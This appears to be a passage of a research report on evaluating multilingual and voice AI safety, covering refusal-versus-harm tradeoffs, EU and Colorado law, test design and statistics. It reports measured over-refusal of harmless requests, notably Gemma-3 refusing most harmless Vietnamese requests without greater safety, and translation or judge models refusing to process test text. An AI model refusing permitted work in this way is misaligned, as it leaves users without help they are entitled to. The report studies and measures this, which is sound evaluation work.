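A developer who finds that a model's safeguards are weak in one language can make them stricter in that language. Suppose the model receives 10,000 requests a day in that language, and 100 of them are harmful. If a stricter threshold cuts harmful answers from 40 to 10 a day but raises the share of harmless requests refused from 5% to 25%, it prevents 30 harmful answers and refuses 1,980 more harmless requests, or 66 for each harmful answer prevented.

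That may be a good trade if the harmful answers concern weapons and a bad one if they concern rude jokes. In either case, the stricter threshold burdens the language's ordinary users, although many of the attackers may not speak the language and many of the people protected may live elsewhere. Leaving the threshold alone keeps the service useful but accepts more risk to everyone.

The blank canvas led to a similar tradeoff in Claude. When a safeguard can barely distinguish harmful text from harmless text, as with the guard models on implicit hate in Arabic, a stricter threshold causes more refusals but adds little protection.

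Comparing models shows the trade-off is partly avoidable. The table uses Yoon and colleagues' results for the hardest harmless requests and a separate set of harmful ones. Qwen3's refusal figures are from runs with its reasoning mode on.

| Language | Harmless refused, Gemma-3 | Harmful answered unsafely, Gemma-3 | Harmless refused, Qwen3 | Harmful answered unsafely, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
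| English | 22% | 5.4% | 17% | 6.7% |
| Chinese | 37% | 7.9% | 22% | 3.5% |
| Vietnamese | 53% | 8.3% | 16% | 7.9% |
| Arabic | 46% | 8.3% | 14% | 7.0% |
| Korean | 33% | 5.7% | 9% | 10.2% |
| Thai | 41% | 3.5% | 10% | 6.7% |

In Korean and Thai, Gemma-3 refused more harmless requests than Qwen3 but gave fewer unsafe replies, so its users were inconvenienced but better protected. In Chinese, Vietnamese and Arabic, it refused far more harmless requests than Qwen3 without being any safer. In Vietnamese, it refused more than half of the harmless requests and gave about as many unsafe replies as Qwen3.

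Better training can sometimes reduce both harmful responses and false refusals. When Neuwinger and colleagues trained Apertus-8B on safety examples in many languages, both rates fell, although the model got worse at mathematics. This kind of training burdens a language's speakers less than a stricter threshold does, but it takes more work than adjusting the threshold. Yoon and colleagues recommend that developers report Safety Cost alongside refusal rates, which would at least show when a safety improvement has made answers worse in one language.

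### What the law requires

Article 42 of the EU's Digital Services Act, as published by the Council of the EU (2022), requires very large online platforms to report on content moderation by language. At least every six months, they must publish accuracy figures for their automated moderation "broken down by each official language of the Member States". They must also report how many people they assign to moderation in each applicable official language, and their linguistic expertise. The European Commission says the accuracy reports include error rates.

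This duty covers platforms' moderation of users' posts, not an AI model's refusals. Platforms must publish how accurate their moderation is, but they don't have to make it equally accurate across languages. The breakdown covers only official languages, so it omits Arabic, which millions of people in the EU speak. It also doesn't separate dialects or accents, so a platform could report good accuracy in German without testing Bavarian.

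In the United States, Colorado came close to a broader rule. Its 2024 AI act defined algorithmic discrimination to include unlawful treatment or impact that disfavours people because of "limited proficiency in the English language" (Colorado General Assembly, 2024). It also listed race and national origin, which are often linked to dialect and accent. The act would have required companies to take reasonable care and to assess the impact of high-risk systems every year.

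Colorado replaced the act before it could take effect on June 30, 2026, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff describes in *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The new law, which applies from January 1, 2027, drops the duty of care and the annual assessments. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that existing state anti-discrimination law will still apply to automated systems that materially influence "consequential decisions". A chatbot's refusal to explain a medicine label would probably not count as such a decision.

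Official guidance on testing could fill some of this gap. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted guidance on running automated benchmarks of language models. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Civil Coalition Letter NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), civil-rights groups urge NIST to recommend tests for unequal treatment and unequal impact in high-stakes uses. They define unequal treatment as different outputs for identical inputs across groups that civil-rights law protects. Read strictly, that definition would miss most differences in how models treat languages and dialects, because a request in African American English and one in standard English are not identical inputs, even when they mean the same thing. Those differences would have to count as unequal impact.

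## How should an evaluation be divided by input condition?

An evaluation needs separate results for each input condition, because an overall refusal rate can't show whether a safeguard works equally well for everyone. Dividing the results requires more test cases and makes false alarms more likely, since some group will score lowest by chance even if the model treats them all alike.

Suppose a company is about to launch a health advice line that runs on a cascaded voice system. Its callers speak English, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic, Swahili or Somali, and they call over a clear internet connection, over a mobile phone line or from a noisy room. The company wants to know how often the system gives harmful answers and refuses harmless questions in each condition.

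### Choosing the conditions

Call records show which languages and connections people use, but they can mislead. If an earlier version of the line handled Somali badly, many Somali speakers will have stopped calling, so the records will understate how many people need the line in Somali. Census figures for the area are a useful check.

Some callers also mix two languages in one sentence, and Sabadin and colleagues recommend testing mixed-language input for the communities that use it. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Mistral Small 4's refusal rate for the same harmful requests differed by 13.7 percentage points depending on which part of an English sentence was in Spanish.

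Call records are a poor guide to which languages attackers will use, because attackers can pick one that none of the company's customers speak. The company could screen 20 more languages with 50 harmful requests each. Chance alone can make one of these languages look bad, so the company should retest the worst ones with new requests before trusting the figures.

### How many cases?

A cell is one combination of language, audio channel and type of request (harmful or harmless). With 200 cases in every cell, a fully crossed test of six languages and three channels needs 6 × 3 × 2 × 200 = 7,200 cases. If the test uses all three channels for one language and only the clear connection for the other five, it has eight combinations of language and channel instead of 18, and needs 8 × 2 × 200 = 3,200 cases.

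| Design | Language and channel combinations | Cases at 200 per cell | Cases at 800 per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully crossed | 18 | 7,200 | 28,800 |
| Channels varied in one language | 8 | 3,200 | 12,800 |
| The same, plus one extra combination | 9 | 3,600 | 14,400 |

The smaller design leaves ten combinations untested, so it can't show whether a bad line worsens the model's behaviour more in some languages than in others. Suppose the company varies the channel only in English, where false refusals rise from 5% on a clear connection to 8% on a phone line. In Somali, the rate on a clear connection is 15%. On a phone line it could be 35% if the speech recogniser already made many errors in Somali, although adding the three-point rise seen in English would predict only 18%. The design would also miss differences in the type of failure, such as a phone line causing harmful answers in Arabic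 and false refusals in Hindi.

English is probably the worst choice for the channel tests, since speech recognisers usually handle it best. Swahili would be more informative. An extra 400 cases would cover Somali on a phone line.

The cheaper design also saves less than the number of cases suggests, because both designs need 400 requests, translations into five languages and 2,400 clear recordings. Software can then make phone and noisy versions of each recording, so the 4,800 phone and noisy cases in the fully crossed test mostly take computing time and some checking of the replies. Full crossing is therefore usually worth it when software can simulate the condition. The cheaper design makes more sense when each new condition needs people, as with dialects or real phone calls.

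### Pairing the requests

Each harmful request should have a harmless counterpart on the same subject with similar wording. "How do I alter a prescription to get more painkillers?" could go with "How do I ask my doctor to alter my painkiller prescription?" A model can't tell these two apart by topic, whereas it could when Aziz and colleagues took harmful and harmless prompts from different collections.

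Every condition must include the harmless requests too. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on a safety filter for 46 languages, describes an early version whose training data included translations of only the harmful prompts. That version flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with high confidence. A test containing only harmful Chinese requests would have missed this error and given the filter an excellent score.

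Pairing conflicts somewhat with the goal of testing how people really speak. Sabadin and colleagues want native speakers to write or validate the cases, because a translated test measures how a system handles translated text. But if Somali speakers write their own requests, those requests have no English versions. The company could have speakers of each of the six languages, including English, write a sixth of the requests, and have people translate each request into the other five. That would keep the pairs without requiring every request to be written in English first.

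### Comprehension and scoring

The company should run the comprehension check in a separate conversation, because asking a model to explain a request may change how it answers. It should then report the results twice, once for all requests and once for those that the model understood in both conditions. When Nawal and colleagues compare harm after a web search, they similarly count only requests for which the model tried to fetch a page in both languages.

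Keeping only the requests that pass checks in every language can change which kinds of harm a test covers. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* began with 300 harmful requests and kept the 190 that passed its automatic checks in all nine language versions. None of the 45 copyright requests passed, and only three of the 20 about chemical and biological weapons did. The checking model returned no verdict on many of the weapons requests, probably because it would not process them. A results table should therefore show how many requests of each kind remain.

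An evaluation needs at least four labels for replies: refusal, harmful answer, harmless answer and unclear. A limit on reply length can distort these labels, because some languages use more tokens per word. Dahir capped replies at 512 tokens. At the tokens-per-word rates measured in that study, this allows about 465 words in English but 205 to 233 in Somali. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, a limit of 1,024 tokens cut off 10.0% of one model's replies, and the share varied by 6.8 percentage points between language versions. A limit of 4,096 tokens cut off 0.8%.

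### Comparing two conditions

McNemar's test shows whether two conditions differ on paired prompts. It uses only the requests whose outcome changed between the conditions, as in the comparison of black and white canvases. Dahir's results for Aya on 100 harmful requests are a simple example.

| | Refused in Somali | Not refused in Somali |
|---|---|---|
| Refused in English | 1 | 82 |
| Not refused in English | 4 | 13 |

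The outcome differed for 86 requests. If each were a coin toss, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 82 to 4 would be

$$p=2\times\frac{\binom{86}{0}+\binom{86}{1}+\binom{86}{2}+\binom{86}{3}+\binom{86}{4}}{2^{86}}\approx 6\times 10^{-20}$$

Here $\binom{86}{4}$ is the number of ways to choose 4 requests out of 86. The tiny p-value shows that the difference in refusals is real, but it doesn't show whether the Somali replies were dangerous.

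Whether a smaller difference is statistically significant depends more on how many requests changed in each direction. Suppose the advice line refuses 10 more of its 200 harmless requests on a phone line than on a clear connection, a gap of 5 percentage points. If 11 requests changed from answered to refused and one changed from refused to answered, p is 0.006. If 18 changed to refused and 8 changed to answered, the gap is the same but p is 0.08.

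The number of pairs that a test needs follows the same logic. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula that can be written for yes-or-no outcomes as

$$N=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(d-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the difference to detect and $d$ is the share of requests whose outcome changes. The two constants set a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To tell an error rate of 20% from one of 10%, the company needs about 102 pairs if 14% of outcomes change. If errors in the two conditions are unrelated, 26% will change and it needs 196.

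Kotawala found that pairing cut the required number of cases by a median factor of 2.15 across 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard. The reduction could be smaller in comparisons between languages, because a model that misunderstands Somali may fail on different requests in Somali than in English.

Running many tests produces some low p-values by chance. Comparing five languages with English on two kinds of error takes ten tests. The Holm correction requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9 and so on, stopping at the first failure. The p-value of 0.006 would fail even if it were the smallest of the ten, because the threshold would be 0.005. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, three differences of about 5.3 points on roughly 190 pairs were not significant after the correction, while Mistral's 13.7-point difference was.

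*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), a real study close to this size, put 199 harmful and 200 harmless prompts to models in English and five Indic languages. It groups all the responses to one prompt in its analysis, because treating them as independent would make the results look more precise than they are.

Paraphrases cause the same problem. Twenty requests with ten paraphrases each make 200 cases, but these may carry little more information than 20 cases would. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore resamples whole questions instead of single paraphrases. It cites Messing, who found that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small.

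### The best-to-worst gap

McNemar's test suits comparisons that the company chose in advance. The gap between the best and worst groups is harder to interpret, because those two groups are picked from the results.

With a true error rate of 10% and 100 cases, a group's measured rate has a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the highest and lowest of ten such measurements are about 3.08 standard deviations apart, so the expected gap is

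$$3.08\times\sqrt{\frac{0.1\times 0.9}{100}}\approx 0.092$$

or 9.2 points, although every group has the same true rate. Four times as many cases only halve it, to 4.6 points. Sabadin and colleagues got the same figures by simulation. The table shows their expected gaps, in percentage points, when every group's true error rate is 10%.

| Number of groups | 50 cases each | 100 cases each | 200 cases each | 400 cases each | 800 cases each |
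|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 12.9 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 15.5 | 11.1 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

A permutation test shows whether an observed gap between groups is larger than chance would produce. The researcher pools all the outcomes, reassigns them to the groups at random while keeping each group's size, and records the new gap. After thousands of repetitions, the average of the recorded gaps is the gap expected under equal treatment. The p-value is the share of recorded gaps that are at least as large as the observed one.

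With paired prompts, the test should shuffle each request's six outcomes among the six languages, without mixing outcomes from different requests. Otherwise it would ignore that some requests are difficult in every language. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing medical risk models, similarly shuffles only among patients with the same outcome. It flags very small groups instead of testing them and warns that too little data is not evidence of equal treatment.

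The usual alternative, a bootstrap, works badly for the gap between the highest and lowest rates. It draws new samples from each group's own results, recalculates the gap each time and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps. This gap can't be negative, so the range will almost never include zero, even when the true gap is zero. Resampling also adds noise to rates that were already noisy, which tends to widen the gap further. In simulations by Sabadin and colleagues with ten groups, the bootstrap interval never included a true gap of zero, and it included a true gap of 10 points only 64% to 76% of the time instead of 95%. A bootstrap remains suitable for comparing two conditions chosen in advance, such as Dahir's English and Somali.

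Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that other common measures of disparity have the same upward bias. They recommend using the variance between groups, because its bias is easy to calculate:

$$\text{expected observed variance}=\text{true variance}+\text{average sampling variance}$$

In the example with ten groups of 100, the sampling variance is 3² = 9 squared points, so the observed variance will average 9 even though the true variance is zero. Subtracting the sampling variance removes the bias. A bootstrap adds sampling noise a second time, so the "double-corrected" estimate subtracts it twice. On a standard income dataset, uncorrected measures showed significant disparities between groups, but the corrected one did not.

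Sabadin and colleagues assume a baseline error rate of 10%. About 200 cases per group then give an 80% chance of detecting one group with an error rate 10 points higher, whether there are 5, 10 or 20 groups. Detecting a 5-point increase takes about 800 per group. The company needs this many cases in every cell it wants to compare, which is why the fully crossed test grows to 28,800 cases. Models that make few errors also need large samples. Telling an error rate of 2% from one of 0.5% takes roughly 860 cases in each group, by the standard formula for two separate groups.

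When Sabadin and colleagues applied the permutation test to safety filters in eleven languages, some apparent differences were no larger than expected by chance. Qwen3Guard 8B's false-alarm rate was 11.2 points higher in the worst language than in the best, but the gap expected by chance was 11.6 points. Its gap in missed hate speech was 68.6 points, against 23.5 expected, so that difference was real. The expected gaps were large partly because the hateful statements came from only about 20 templates per language, which made the expected gap for missed hate about 1.7 times as large as it would be with independent cases.

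### Translators that refuse or change the request

Most safety tests for low-resource languages still rely on translation, according to Lemofouet and colleagues, and translation can change what a request means. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), Gemma 3 12B labelled requests as harmful or harmless before and after translation. It labelled 6.7% of the harmful English requests harmless once they were translated. Some of those labels are probably mistakes. But if 6.7% of the requests had truly become harmless, a perfect model would refuse only 93.3% of the translated set, and the results would wrongly show a safety gap of almost 7 points between the languages.

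Translation models also refuse harmful text. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that a Swahili refusal entered the data as if it were a translated prompt, because the software checked only for refusals in English. Whether a model refuses can depend on the target language. *MultiSlav* (2025) tested two older models and found that "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" could be translated into Polish but triggered a content filter when translated into Czech. If an evaluator dropped failed translations, the Czech test would be milder than the Polish one.

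HaloGuard's developers now compare each translation with 16 typical refusals, using software that scores similarity of meaning across languages. Refusals scored 0.85 to 0.95 and genuine translations 0.40 to 0.61, so the two are easy to separate. Another filter removes repetitive text, which made up over 27% of one provider's Yoruba output. Automatic checks of translation accuracy were less reliable. Manual review had found 30 Amharic translations of harmful prompts accurate, but the checking model rejected 29 of them.

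The advice line therefore needs bilingual people to confirm that each version asks for the same thing and is equally harmful. For 400 requests in five languages, they would check 2,000 translations. Checking a smaller sample saves work, but if they find no errors in 100 translations, the true error rate could still be almost 4%.

### Machine-written dialect

*HaloGuard 1.0* notes that translation models tend to turn slang into formal prose. Software that writes dialect can also get the grammar wrong, and quality varies widely between methods. In *DialectLLM* (2026), native speakers of six English dialects preferred text from a method built with linguists to text from an earlier automatic method in about 99% of cases, often because the earlier method's text had awkward or incorrect grammar.

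A suitable check already exists for African American English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) asked annotators whether the standard version kept the meaning and sentiment of the original, and whether the dialect sounded like something they or someone they knew might write. It also recorded whether each annotator spoke the dialect. A company can ask speakers of any dialect the same questions and drop the pairs that fail. A control version with typing errors, as in the image-prompt study, helps show whether a model reacts to the dialect or only to unusual spelling.

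### Synthetic voices

Synthetic voices make it easy to pair recordings, but they can be a poor substitute for real callers. *Synthetic Twins* (2026) compared synthetic and real speech in tests of Turkish speech recognisers. On one collection, a synthetic test set was only as useful as about 10 real recordings. Cloning the speakers of a small real sample, and using that sample to choose the software and recording channel, made the synthetic set as useful as 70 to 122 real recordings. The paper concludes that synthetic speech can be used to compare recognisers roughly, but not to measure their absolute accuracy or find where they fail.

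Evaluators can check a synthetic voice by having people read part of the test. *Hearing is Believing?* did this with 100 maths questions, one synthetic voice and three human readers. Qwen2-Audio scored 47% with the synthetic voice and 47% to 51% with the human readers. One of its two sycophancy scores with the synthetic voice also fell within the human range, but the other was 23.5, below the human range of 25.5 to 36.2. A synthetic voice can therefore be adequate for one measure and doubtful for another. The experiment did not compare accents.

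Ratings of naturalness are a bad way to check a synthetic accent. *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (2026) shows that automatic naturalness scores tend to be lower for real people who are less proficient in the language. A company that kept only the highest-scoring voices could therefore remove the strong accents it wanted to test. It would do better to ask people from the community whether they recognise the accent.

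Each accent also needs several voices. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) points out that accents vary continuously and lists its small number of voices per condition as a limitation. If one synthetic speaker reads all 200 Somali requests, the company learns how its system treats that voice, which may not be how it treats other Somali speakers.

### Judges that are weaker in some languages

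An AI judge can make two groups look different when the model treats them the same. Suppose the true harmful-response rate is 20% in both English and Swahili. The judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies in both languages, but it catches 90% of harmful replies in English and only 60% in Swahili. The measured rate is then 22% in English and 16% in Swahili, so Swahili speakers appear better protected.

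The review *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found studies that would not reveal differences in a judge's accuracy between languages. One used a judge for Arabic that had been validated only in English. Another reported a correlation of 0.948 between the judge's scores and expert grades, but pooled two languages. In the joint test by AI safety institutes, human disagreement with the judge ranged from 5% or less in some languages to 18.9% in Japanese, so a rate measured in one language can't be assumed to hold in others.

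People should therefore label a random sample of replies in every language without seeing the judge's verdict. They can then correct the measured rate with a method that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) cites:

$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{measured rate}-\text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{detection rate}-\text{false-alarm rate}}$$

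For Swahili, this gives (0.16 − 0.05)/(0.60 − 0.05) = 0.20, the correct figure. The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the detection rate, and a random sample may contain very few harmful answers (Dahir's contained six). To get enough of them, the company can also test the judge on replies that people have already labelled harmful.

Most of this effort should go to harmful answers. In an audit of 185 replies, *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* found that both of its AI judges matched human labels better on refusals than on harmful answers. Judges can also refuse to label a reply, as Dahir's did, and people should label those replies so that they are not left out of the results.

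### What the results should look like

Each rate needs an interval. The standard formula, which assumes a bell-shaped distribution, fails when a rate is near 0% or 100%, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases. Llama refused all 100 of Dahir's English requests, for which the standard formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval runs from 96% to 100%. For a measured rate $p$ in $n$ cases, with $z=1.96$, it is

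$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

The table shows invented results for the advice line in the smaller design, with the channels varied in Swahili. Each row covers 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests, and 95% Wilson intervals are in brackets.

| Condition | Understood, of 400 | Harmful answers, of 200 | Harmless refused, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
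| English, clear | 396 | 8: 4.0% (2.0–7.7) | 10: 5.0% (2.7–9.0) |
| Spanish, clear | 392 | 10: 5.0% (2.7–9.0) | 12: 6.0% (3.5–10.2) |
| Hindi, clear | 384 | 12: 6.0% (3.5–10.2) | 16: 8.0% (5.0–12.6) |
| Arabic, clear | 388 | 10: 5.0% (2.7–9.0) | 20: 10.0% (6.6–14.9) |
| Swahili, clear | 364 | 20: 10.0% (6.6–14.9) | 14: 7.0% (4.2–11.4) |
| Somali, clear | 312 | 16: 8.0% (5.0–12.6) | 44: 22.0% (16.8–28.2) |
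| Swahili, phone | 320 | 14: 7.0% (4.2–11.4) | 30: 15.0% (10.7–20.6) |
| Swahili, noisy room | 336 | 16: 8.0% (5.0–12.6) | 24: 12.0% (8.2–17.2) |

A second table compares the six languages on the clear connection. Its last two rows are approximate and treat the cases as independent. With the request-level data, the company would shuffle within requests instead.

| | Harmful answers | Harmless refused |
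|---|---|---|
| Best-served language | English, 4.0% | English, 5.0% |
| Worst-served language | Swahili, 10.0% | Somali, 22.0% |
| Best-to-worst gap | 6.0 points | 17.0 points |
| Gap expected under equal treatment | 4.4 points | 5.3 points |
| Shuffles with a gap at least as large | about 1 in 6 | fewer than 1 in 1,000 |

Somali speakers clearly face more false refusals. The model misunderstood 88 of the 400 Somali requests, so the company should check how many of the refusals were responses to misunderstood requests. The evidence that Swahili speakers get more harmful answers is weak. An ordinary test of English against Swahili alone would give a p-value of about 0.02, but it wouldn't account for these being the lowest and highest of six results.

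Developers and researchers rarely publish all of this. Anthropic discusses both kinds of error in its system card for Claude Opus 5. Its card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives rates for both, but pooled across seven languages, so readers can't calculate the gap between the best and worst languages.

*HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark, reports refusals separately for nine languages, with 400 answers in each. GPT-4o declined no questions in English, 1.5% in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu. Its overall rate was 0.44%, or about 16 refusals. Swahili and Zulu account for 14 of them, which is unlikely to be chance. The newer GPT-5.4 declined only 0.06% overall. These figures cover only explicit refusals of medical questions, so they measure just one of the two errors.

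Tests of voice agents vary fewer conditions. Negi and colleagues found 21 benchmarks that test whether an agent carries out a task correctly. Of these, eleven varied the acoustics, six included a language other than English and five used real human speech. Their proposed reporting standard would require reports to give the language, accent and noise for every result. They audited ten randomly chosen reports, and none met the full standard, which also covers matters such as response time.

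Dahir's Somali study comes closest to the model table, with counts, intervals, paired tests and a check on harmless requests. But those requests were only in Somali, so the study can't show whether Somali speakers face more false refusals than English speakers do.
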